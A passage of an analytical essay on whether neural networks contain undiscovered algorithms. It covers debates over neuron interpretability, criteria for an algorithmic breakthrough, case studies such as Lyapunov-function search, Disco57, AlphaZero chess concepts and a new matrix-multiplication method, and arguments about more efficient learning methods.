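Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, presented a much more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped produce. In his view, neurons are mostly understandable as they are, and researchers can study them without first training a second network to untangle them.

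He reinterprets the cat and car neuron as responding to a V shape found in both, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026). If so, the neuron would detect a single feature, and cats and cars would only be the most noticeable places where it occurs.

Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit he and Chris Olah found in the same network in 2019. Information about cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs, and they took this to mean the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. He and Olah found only one such circuit, and he knows of no other published example.

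Much of Cammarata's case rests on retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He blames weak tools for examining the later layers and faults in the architecture that made those layers learn badly. He applied other people's architectural improvements for helping deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data. In the retrained network, he finds 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

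Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. He found instead that the smaller network's neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is fairly direct evidence about one family of image networks, though "easy to interpret" is still his judgement.

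He describes a pattern in language models called recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually takes on functions similar to those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its functions were unrelated.

Each neuron in a modern language model can be active in a positive or negative direction, and Cammarata counts each direction separately, calling it a pole. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable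 by its most generous measure.

He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weight to give a neuron's weaker responses. Even if the estimate is right, a model with a million neurons would have 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands.

### Testing the neurons

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim more quantitatively on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts to which the model routed it, and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%.

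A 2.9% rise in loss is larger than it sounds because much of a language model's loss is unavoidable. Suppose the loss is 2.5, of which 1.9 is unavoidable and better training could remove the other 0.6. A 2.9% rise adds about 0.07, which increases the removable part by 12%. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, a model that much worse could have been trained with less than a third of the compute. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the weaker activity is not all noise.

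Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Replacing a neuron with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it, at least where the neuron was strongly active. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several important ones.

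A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme gives partial support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 becomes active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the fourth Gospel. It makes the model more likely to answer "John" in both cases, so its activity is less arbitrary than it first seems. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

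They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. So a researcher may label every neuron involved in recalling a fact and still have to explain how so many of them together produce one answer.

Larger models need more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's removal test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

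| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In larger Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The falling share fits Goodfire's picture of sparse activity, but a complete account of how the largest model produces one token might still have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one had a clear label.

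The choice of test passages matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to trick a model, and invented sequences whose rule the model has to learn from the prompt. A good explanation should predict a model's behaviour on these passages better than reading the prompt does. The invented sequences are especially relevant to the argument because a label such as "responds to cars" is unlikely to reveal how a model learns a new rule.

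### From 90% to less than 0.01%

According to *Media Monitor*, Hilton responded to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it not much better than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

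According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The money at stake is a reason to want other groups to repeat the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to do.

The two percentages differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose role a person can describe. Hilton's work on small networks suggests a much stricter measure, namely how much of a network's performance a person can derive from its weights. A description of a neuron helps with this only if it is precise enough to calculate with and the researcher also knows how the network combines thousands of described neurons.

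Both figures could be roughly right, because a small gap in understanding the parts of a network can become a large gap in understanding the whole. Suppose that each neuron has a 90% chance of being understood, and that an explanation fails if it includes even one that isn't. An explanation involving 20 neurons would then succeed about 12% of the time, and one involving 90 neurons less than 0.01% of the time. The second assumption is too strict, since real networks often tolerate the loss of a few neurons, and Hilton did not derive his figure this way.

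The argument about breakthroughs needs a standard between these two. Hilton's requires more than identifying an algorithm, since a person can recognize long multiplication without being able to calculate how often a tired child will get it wrong. Cammarata's requires less, since labeling each neuron in the modular addition network would show which sums activate it, but not how the neurons' outputs add up to produce the answer. If Cammarata is right, researchers have a much better starting point for finding algorithms in large models, but premise 4 still holds for nearly everything those models do.

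### From "unexplained" to "unknown"

An unexplained ability might rest on an unknown algorithm, a familiar algorithm that nobody has recognized, heuristics, or stored answers. How strongly the lack of an explanation suggests an unknown algorithm depends on how often researchers would fail to explain the ability in each case.

Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that an ability uses an unknown algorithm. Let a be the chance that researchers fail to explain the ability if it does, and b the chance that they fail if it doesn't. After a failure, the probability becomes

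p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unexplained part of a model uses an unknown algorithm. If nobody has tried to explain that part, the lack of an explanation leaves the chance at 10%. If researchers try, using tools that fail on 95% of unknown algorithms and 90% of everything else, their failure raises the chance only to 10.5%. If better tools let them explain most familiar methods, so that they fail on only 20% of everything else, the same failure raises it to about 35%.

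With large models, researchers are probably much closer to the first case, since they can fail to explain even a 432-weight network trained to find the second-largest number. If Goodfire's approach works, it would help the argument by letting researchers reliably recognize familiar methods. The abilities they still couldn't explain would then be much better candidates for unknown methods.

A more specific kind of failure would be stronger evidence of an undiscovered algorithm. Researchers could take one ability, list every known method for it, and work out what each method predicts will happen when they alter a value inside the network. If all of those predictions failed while the model kept answering new and difficult questions correctly, the model would be unlikely to be using a known method. It could still be using a collection of heuristics, so the questions would have to include cases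 chosen to make heuristics fail.

Researchers could also find evidence of unknown algorithms without looking inside a network, because it performs a limited number of operations for each token. Suppose a model answered a type of problem in a single token, with no written working, and every known method needed far more operations than the model had performed. If it succeeded on hard cases too numerous to store, it would have to be using a method that needs fewer operations and that people don't know. Claude Mythos 5.2's skill at solving problems without written reasoning makes this kind of test more practical, but the skill alone doesn't show that the model uses an unknown method, because a familiar one carried out inside the network would produce the same answers.

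## What would make a learned procedure a breakthrough

Even if researchers ran such a test and found a model using a method nobody knew, they would still need separate support for the fifth premise, that some learned procedures are breakthroughs. A new method can be worthless, as with the pizza method for modular addition, which was new to people but which nobody has a use for.

"Breakthrough" has no technical definition, but four conditions cover most of what people mean when they use the word for an algorithm:

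1. It does something that no known method could do, or does it far more cheaply.
2. It is new as a method, and not just an old method on a faster computer.
3. It works for more than one task.
4. Somebody can state it, and others can build on it.

An algorithm can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a program that checked maps in an ordinary way helped settle a famous question in 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer spent over a month checking 1,834 basic maps. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) points out that the program did what Appel and Haken would have done by hand, only much faster.

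Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone has to be able to state the method. The condition can require at most that somebody could state it, because the argument concerns procedures that nobody has identified yet. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process opaque to people who don't currently know everything about it that matters for judging its results, and essentially opaque if their nature prevents them from ever knowing this. People could eventually identify a breakthrough that is merely opaque, but they could never extract an essentially opaque one from the network.

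### Aspirin and lithium

The best argument against requiring anyone to understand a breakthrough comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and they have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades without knowing how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London uses both drugs to argue that doctors often can't explain why their treatments work. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes straightforward uses of opaque medical AI, treats this argument as the best objection to its own case.

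Deep learning has already led to a similar discovery. A network identified halicin, a molecule with an unusual structure for an antibiotic, but gave little indication of how the molecule would kill bacteria. As *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* (2026) recounts, experiments then showed that halicin worked against several pathogens and in infected mice.

Humphreys gives a more general reason to relax the condition. He argues that in many sciences computers are now better authorities than people, and that their methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". If so, it would be odd to count only what a person can follow as progress. Humphreys was writing about simulations, whose makers usually know the rules they started from. People know even less about the process inside a trained network.

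But lithium also shows the drawbacks of not knowing why something works. According to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, seven decades of research have not revealed its mechanism, and it affects nearly every biochemical system researchers have examined. Doctors therefore have no laboratory test to predict which patients will respond, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version. An algorithm that no one could explain would still be useful, but computer scientists couldn't prove that it always works or adapt it to a new problem.

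Lithium is also easier to work with than a trained network, because everyone knows which ingredient produces the effect. A network is more like a plant extract that cures a disease. Anyone can copy the extract, but nobody has isolated the active compound. A researcher who isolated the right part of a network might be able to use it in other programs without fully understanding it, which would be a partial step towards building on it.

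### Understanding with a model, and understanding the model

Philosophers of science have also defended opaque models. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can learn about the world from a model without knowing how it works in detail. For example, a climate scientist whose model includes factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, doesn't need to know which of several possible methods the computer uses to calculate them.

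In Sullivan's view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She compares three networks that are equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. It adds to doctors' understanding because they already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer.
- Another predicts diseases from medical records, but it may partly be tracking earlier doctors' decisions to order tests.
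- A third tries to tell which of two people is gay from five photographs of each, and succeeds 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. It reveals very little about the origins of sexual orientation, because it relies partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles.

*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) questions this account and treats such networks as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern but not what produces it.

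Even if Sullivan is right, her defence doesn't carry over to algorithms. She asks whether an opaque model can help people understand something else, such as cancer, whereas people searching for algorithmic breakthroughs want to understand the method inside the network. The climate scientist can ignore how the computer works out factorials, but someone looking for a better way to compute them needs to know how the computer does it.

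*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that opacity does no harm when scientists use a network only to get ideas, which they then justify in some other way. In one example, mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They used the three measurements that mattered most to propose a formula, found exceptions to it, corrected it and proved the result.

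The mathematicians used a learned procedure to discover the theorem. People can state the theorem and build on it, and its proof doesn't depend on the network. But the mathematicians didn't discover the procedure itself, because nobody worked out how the network combined the measurements.

Duede's other example is a network that predicts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant. But in 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a model that had only two adjustable numbers, so beating the best theory did not require a sophisticated method.

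Mathematics sets a higher standard. Duede and Davey argue that if nobody can follow a genius's reasoning, a long record of correct answers is a good reason to trust the next one but doesn't give anyone mathematical knowledge. They say the same of an opaque network. If the network also writes a proof, and a program that people understand verifies it, people do gain mathematical knowledge, even if the proof is too long to read. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Following the mathematician William Thurston, it holds that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, and that formal arguments are not enough for this.

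The fifth premise therefore has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a method can count as a breakthrough even if nobody can state it. This is fairly easy to support, since networks clearly do some things that no other known method can, but it adds little to what their performance already shows. The strong version requires that somebody be able to state the method, so it predicts that people who looked hard enough would find one worth publishing. This claim is much more interesting, and it needs evidence from cases in which people tried to learn something new from a network.

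### A network that finds proofs of stability

When someone pushes a pendulum, friction brings it back to rest. For many other systems, it is hard to tell whether the effect of a small push will stay small. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that a system is stable if it has a function that behaves like energy. The function must be zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and grow without limit with distance from that point. Its value must also never increase as the system moves. Nobody knows a general method for finding such a function.

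Suppose that x changes at a rate of −x + 6y, and y changes at a rate of −2x − y³. An obvious guess is x² + y². But at the point where x and y are both 1, x is rising at a rate of 5 and y is falling at a rate of 3, so x² + y² changes at a rate of 2 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 4. It increases, so the guess fails. The function x² + 3y² works, because its rate of change is

2x(−x + 6y) + 6y(−2x − y³) = −2x² − 6y⁴

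which is never positive. Anyone can check this in one line, but finding the function takes some thought even in this simple case.

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers to find these functions. They needed many solved examples of a problem that people mostly can't solve, so they worked backwards. They picked a random function, constructed a system of equations for which it was a valid answer, and simplified the equations to hide how they had made them. Their main training set contained a million systems.

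The networks didn't simply learn to reverse this construction. One that had trained only on backward examples solved 73% of a set of systems made in the ordinary direction, and adding just 300 easier examples to the million raised this to 83%. Alfarano and colleagues then generated random systems, removed those that were obviously unstable, and compared their best networks with existing tools:

| Random systems | Number tested | Standard solver | Best earlier AI tool | Best new network |
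|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 65,215 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 60,412 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 19,746 | Does not apply | 3.5% | 12.7% |

The last row is the most impressive, because no general algorithm exists for those systems and the network solved about 2,500 of them. Nobody knows how many of the others are stable, so 12.7% could be most of the solvable systems or a small fraction of them. Each network guessed up to 50 times per system, and separate programs checked the guesses. For non-polynomial systems, the strictest check guaranteed that an answer was correct only within a chosen distance of the resting point.

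Alfarano and colleagues also tested 25 first-year master's students who were taking a course on the subject. Each student had 30 minutes to solve three systems. Overall, they solved 9.33%, compared with 84% for the network. But the standard solver can handle all of these systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the network went beyond existing methods.

The answers are explicit formulas, but the procedure that produces them "remains a black box", according to Alfarano and colleagues. It could be a general method that would count as a major discovery. It could also be a large stock of associations between kinds of equations and kinds of functions, made useful by the 50 guesses and the checking. The part that other researchers can adapt is the trick of generating examples backwards, which people invented as part of the training procedure and which Alfarano and colleagues call their key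 innovation.

### A learning rule in the form of a network

Researchers normally write the rule by which a game-playing program learns from its successes and failures. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer search for such a rule. The team represented the rule as a neural network, used it to train a population of other networks to play games, and repeatedly adjusted the rule in the direction that made those networks learn better.

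On a standard set of Atari games, the resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on a scale where a human player scores 1. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), this beat every earlier human-designed rule. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used in the search. A search using a more varied set of games produced another version, Disco103, which did even better.

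Disco57 is a learned training procedure that works on more than the games used to discover it. This counts against Byrnes's view that people are better placed than an automated search to design learning algorithms. However, people designed the form the rule could take, and the search improved the rule in small steps, so the search was unlikely to arrive at a completely different idea of what reinforcement learning is.

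The rule makes the players predict certain quantities, and the search determined what those quantities mean. Oh and colleagues found that these quantities carry information about the near future, such as upcoming large rewards and how undecided the player will be between actions. This suggests that the rule contains something new, but the finding falls far short of a formula that a textbook could print. Researchers can use the rule without understanding it, as doctors use lithium. To improve it, they can run the search again with more games and compute.

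### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and it plays better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so only part of its skill is in the weights. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best players.

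"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones. The paper called these directions concepts, and kept only those that passed two tests. Training on positions that illustrated the concept had to help another network, which lacked it, choose AlphaZero's moves. The concept also had to fit the network activity produced by AlphaZero's games better than the activity produced by human games. A concept that passes the second test is more likely to be new, but some player may still have had the idea before.

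Schut and colleagues turned each remaining concept into a set of puzzles instead of describing it in words. Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
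| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each percentage represents only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster improved by just one puzzle. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards. That would be unlikely by chance if both sets were equally hard, but the difficulty varied. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments on the new puzzles but then chose a different one.

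In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens the protection around Black's king, which allows White to give up the queen several moves later and still have the better position. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses with a bishop, but Schut and colleagues think the connection with the queen sacrifice may be new.

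They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies ideas, because it never learned human rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. If so, much of what they extracted is a new use of familiar ideas. Not all of it was easy to teach. One concept favoured controlling space over having more pieces, and a grandmaster who solved a puzzle on it before the lesson failed a new one afterwards.

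Of these cases, this is the best evidence that people can learn something new from inside a network. It also shows that they can learn an idea without anyone stating it. But a player who learned a concept from puzzles can't write it into a program or prove when it works, so it isn't yet an algorithm that others can build on.

### A method that an AI wrote down

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including whenever they run a neural network. The standard method needs eight multiplications for a pair of 2 × 2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. A programmer can cut each larger matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and multiply the blocks themselves the same way. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains how this turns a fast method for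 small matrices into a fast method for large ones.

Doubling the width and height of the matrices then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. Mathematicians describe this growth with an exponent, which is 3 for the standard method because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps.

| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
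| Best method in August 2026 | 2.3713 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

The August figure comes from *Matrix Multiplication*, a web page that tracks the record. Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI then published a faster method found by its AI, and that outside researchers re-proved the result. He adds that in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have an exponent lower than 9/4, along with a version of the exponent result for the proof checker Lean.

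People can also be confident that the method is new. Many of the earlier improvements used versions of the laser method. *Matrix Multiplication* cites a 2015 proof that even broad generalizations of it can't get the exponent below about 2.3078, so a method that reaches 2.25 must work differently. But the exponent only describes performance on very large matrices, so it doesn't show that the method is faster at the sizes people normally use.

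A model wrote this method out, and mathematicians can check it without knowing anything about the model. Nobody recovered the method from the model's weights, and it needn't have been there beforehand, just as Strassen's method needn't have been in his brain before 1969. The model may have found it by trying many ideas and keeping those that worked. Its weights do contain whatever procedure allowed it to find the method, but nobody can state that procedure.

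| | Does something new | New as a method | Works beyond one task | People can state it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's way of finding Lyapunov functions | Yes | Unknown | Not shown | No |
| Disco57's learning rule | Yes | Partly | Yes, on other games | No, but they can use it |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Probably | Mostly new uses of old ideas | No | Not as rules, but they can learn some |
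| OpenAI's way of multiplying matrices | Yes | Yes | Yes, wherever people multiply large matrices | Yes |
| The model's way of finding that method | Yes | Unknown | Probably | No |

Only OpenAI's way of multiplying matrices clearly meets all four conditions, and it is a network's output, not a procedure the network learned. The argument requires networks to contain such algorithms, and finding one doesn't show that. AI's recent mathematical discoveries support the argument only indirectly, by showing that the procedures behind them are powerful.

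These discoveries also weaken one practical reason for searching the weights, because someone who needs a new algorithm can now ask a model to devise one. Asking a model to explain its own methods is less reliable. Claude, for example, described the school method of addition when it had used another.

### Designs inspired by trained networks

Studying a learned procedure can also help people design better networks, even if it doesn't give them a complete new algorithm. At least two architectures drew on research of this kind.

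The first is H3, from *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). It is a state-space model, which carries forward a memory of fixed size, somewhat like an LSTM. Such models need less compute than transformers on long texts, but at the time they were clearly worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* tested them on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The existing models struggled to recall earlier tokens and to compare tokens with one another, and H3 has parts designed to do both.

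Models with about 125 million weights then learned to predict web text. Their perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and lower is better. The transformer scored 20.6. A model made only of H3 layers came within 0.4 of that, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0.

On the scaling curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a transformer would need about 1.6 times as much compute to improve by that amount. This estimate is rough because the curve comes from different text, but it puts the gain at about the size they measured for the AdamW optimizer. H3 also influenced Mamba, a later and better-known architecture. Induction heads were useful here mainly for diagnosing what the models that used less compute lacked, and people then had to invent a way to supply it.

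*MesaNet* (2025) builds on the discovery by von Oswald and colleagues that trained attention layers can fit a line to examples in the prompt by gradient descent. If training tends to produce a rough version of this procedure, people might do better by building in an exact one. In the earlier example, which paired 1 with 3 and 2 with 6 and asked what goes with 4, gradient descent approached the answer step by step. A MesaNet layer instead aims directly for the slope that fits best:

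(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) / (1² + 2²) = 3

This gives the right prediction, 12, at once. Real layers work with long lists of numbers instead of single numbers, and finding the best fit takes extra computation for every token. The method is least squares, which mathematicians have used for over 200 years, but von Oswald's research suggested a new use for it inside neural network layers.

The measured gains are small. In one comparison, MesaNet averaged 40.6% on four tests that require language models to use more than the last few words. Among other designs with a fixed-size memory, Mamba2 averaged 39.0%, DeltaNet 40.2% and Gated DeltaNet 40.8%. An ordinary transformer did best, with 42.2%. On eight other tests, MesaNet averaged 49.7%, but a model whose attention layers each reached back only four tokens averaged 47.8%, so those tests hardly distinguish between designs.

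Both architectures started from learned procedures that people already recognized, so their modest gains don't show how much extracting an unfamiliar one would help.

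## Whether better training methods remain to be found

H3 and MesaNet are new training procedures, and both gave small gains. The second reading of AI's history predicts much larger gains, on the reasoning that if hardware brought the field this far with few new ideas, undiscovered ideas could take it a lot further.

AI progress through scaling does not by itself imply that better training methods remain to be found. Suppose researchers have found ten important improvements to training. The history so far would look the same whether they had explored nearly all the possibilities, in which case ten is about all there are, or only 1% of them, in which case about a thousand exist.

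How the number of discoveries changes as people keep looking is a better clue. Another search of the same size should find about ten more improvements if 990 remain, and nothing if none remain. *An apple-picking model for AI R&D* treats the NanoGPT speedrun as a public record of human effort on one problem, and METR's estimates for that competition suggest that each new speed record took about the same amount of work. So many improvements probably remain, at least small ones for a small model. Inventions as big as the transformer are too rare to show a trend.

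### Twenty years of words

The human brain provides evidence independent of the history of AI, because people learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day, or a little over two hours of continuous speech, encounters about 146 million words by age 20. The 8-billion-weight model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words.

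| Person's intake | Words by age 20 | Model's words for each of the person's |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words a day | 146 million | 77,000 |
| Speech during every waking minute | 1.05 billion | 10,700 |

The first row is a guess about an ordinary life and the second is close to a physical limit, so the ratio is at least 10,000 and probably several times that. If a training procedure could learn as much from as little text, with the same amount of calculation per word, it would cut training compute by the same factor. But a brain keeps working between words, and a procedure that processed each sentence thousands of times could need very little text and still save no compute.

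The comparison also makes people look more efficient at learning than they are. Language models learn dozens of languages, along with programming, law and the plots of obscure novels, and no 20-year-old knows all that. Some of the extra text is needed for this breadth, though nobody has worked out how much.

A common objection is that people learn from their other senses too. By a widely used estimate, one eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 20 years of waking life, that comes to roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 16 times the maximum that 15 trillion tokens could carry. But most of those bits are repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. People blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, so all that visual data can't be essential, though they can still touch, hear and act on the world.

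Evolution is harder to discount, because hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn's brain, which doesn't start out like a network with random weights. However, the human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes. The genome is too small to list the strength of every connection in the brain, so evolution must pass on mostly a plan for building a brain and rules for how it learns. If those rules are good and general, they are the kind of training procedure that is missing under the second reading. If they amount to hundreds of special arrangements for faces, speech, fear and so on, there may be no single invention to find.

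How far a better procedure could surpass the brain is even less certain. One estimate, discussed in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), relies on the Chinchilla rule that model size and training data should grow together. By that rule, a human brain is much too large for how little it experiences, and the ideal would be a brain the size of a honeybee's that learned for a million years. The two would use comparable amounts of computation, since a honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts the estimate. His doubt is reasonable because DeepMind measured the rule on transformers trained on text, and nobody knows whether brains follow it.

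### An algorithm simple enough to write

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain's advantage comes largely from a learning algorithm that people could understand and program. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he describes a "neocortex subsystem" that takes in sensations and rewards, builds a predictive model of the world, and chooses actions that should lead to high rewards. A separate part of the brain calculates the rewards. Engineers could leave out most of that part, since a computer doesn't need to regulate a heart rate or instinctively fear spiders.

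Byrnes expects the brain's learning algorithm to be fairly simple because the learning algorithms people have already invented are simple. They rest on general principles, such as gradient descent or the assumption that things are often composed of other things. He attributes the complexity of an adult's mind to what the algorithm has learned. He compares the genome to the code that trains a network, a childhood to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained network.

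Byrnes considers why evolution took billions of years to produce a technological civilization if the algorithm is so simple. He answers that a good learning algorithm also needs suitable rewards, a large enough brain, and a culture full of ideas to learn from. Early humans had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, or to listen when nobody was sharing. On why AI researchers haven't found the algorithm, he points out that they hadn't found the transformer in 2015 either.

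Byrnes also argues that people will write this algorithm themselves rather than leave the job to an automated search, partly because learning algorithms are simple to state but take a lot of computation to run. He compares the problem to flight, which engineers achieved by studying birds and aerodynamics and testing what they built, not by breeding generations of simulated flying machines. He says people likewise invented, understood and programmed every famous learning algorithm. He also expects a learning algorithm buried inside a trained network to run many orders of magnitude slower than one written as explicit code, because its structure would be hidden from programmers and their software tools, so they couldn't streamline it.

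The comparison with flight is the weaker part of this argument because automated search already does much of the design work in machine learning, unlike in aviation. People can also limit the loss of speed by choosing an architecture whose operations run well on available chips, then letting training determine how to use them.

A more direct reply is that a counterexample already exists. Byrnes says a general intelligence should be able to read a book and understand the subject better afterward. GPT-3 could read an article in its prompt and answer questions about it, using a method that came from training and that nobody programmed. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that this counts as learning in the mathematical sense, but notes that models do not explicitly store what they observe and that they rely on prior knowledge as well as any examples in the prompt.

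Byrnes thinks something important is missing. A person who works on a problem for ten minutes spends the last five using an understanding that did not exist at the start, whereas GPT-3's weights stay fixed throughout. Later models can write notes to themselves as they work, but in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes denies that this fills the gap. He argues that a language model could in principle follow any program's instructions step by step without understanding what the program does, so the fact that something can happen in a prompt shows very little.

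The newsletter Interconnects takes nearly the opposite view. It treats continued learning on the job as a systems problem that companies can solve by giving models better access to the right information, and it predicts something that feels like rapid adaptation by 2027. If this view is right, a model with frozen weights should keep getting better at an unfamiliar subject over months of work, whereas if Byrnes is right, it should stall once the work requires it to build new concepts on top of other new concepts.

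Neither side would settle the second reading by winning this argument, which is about who or what will find the better learning algorithm. Learning from a prompt and the reinforcement-learning rule Disco57 both suggest that an automated search can find at least some such algorithms. Even if Byrnes is wrong about the search, he could still be right that a much better algorithm exists.

### Ideas that lose every small test

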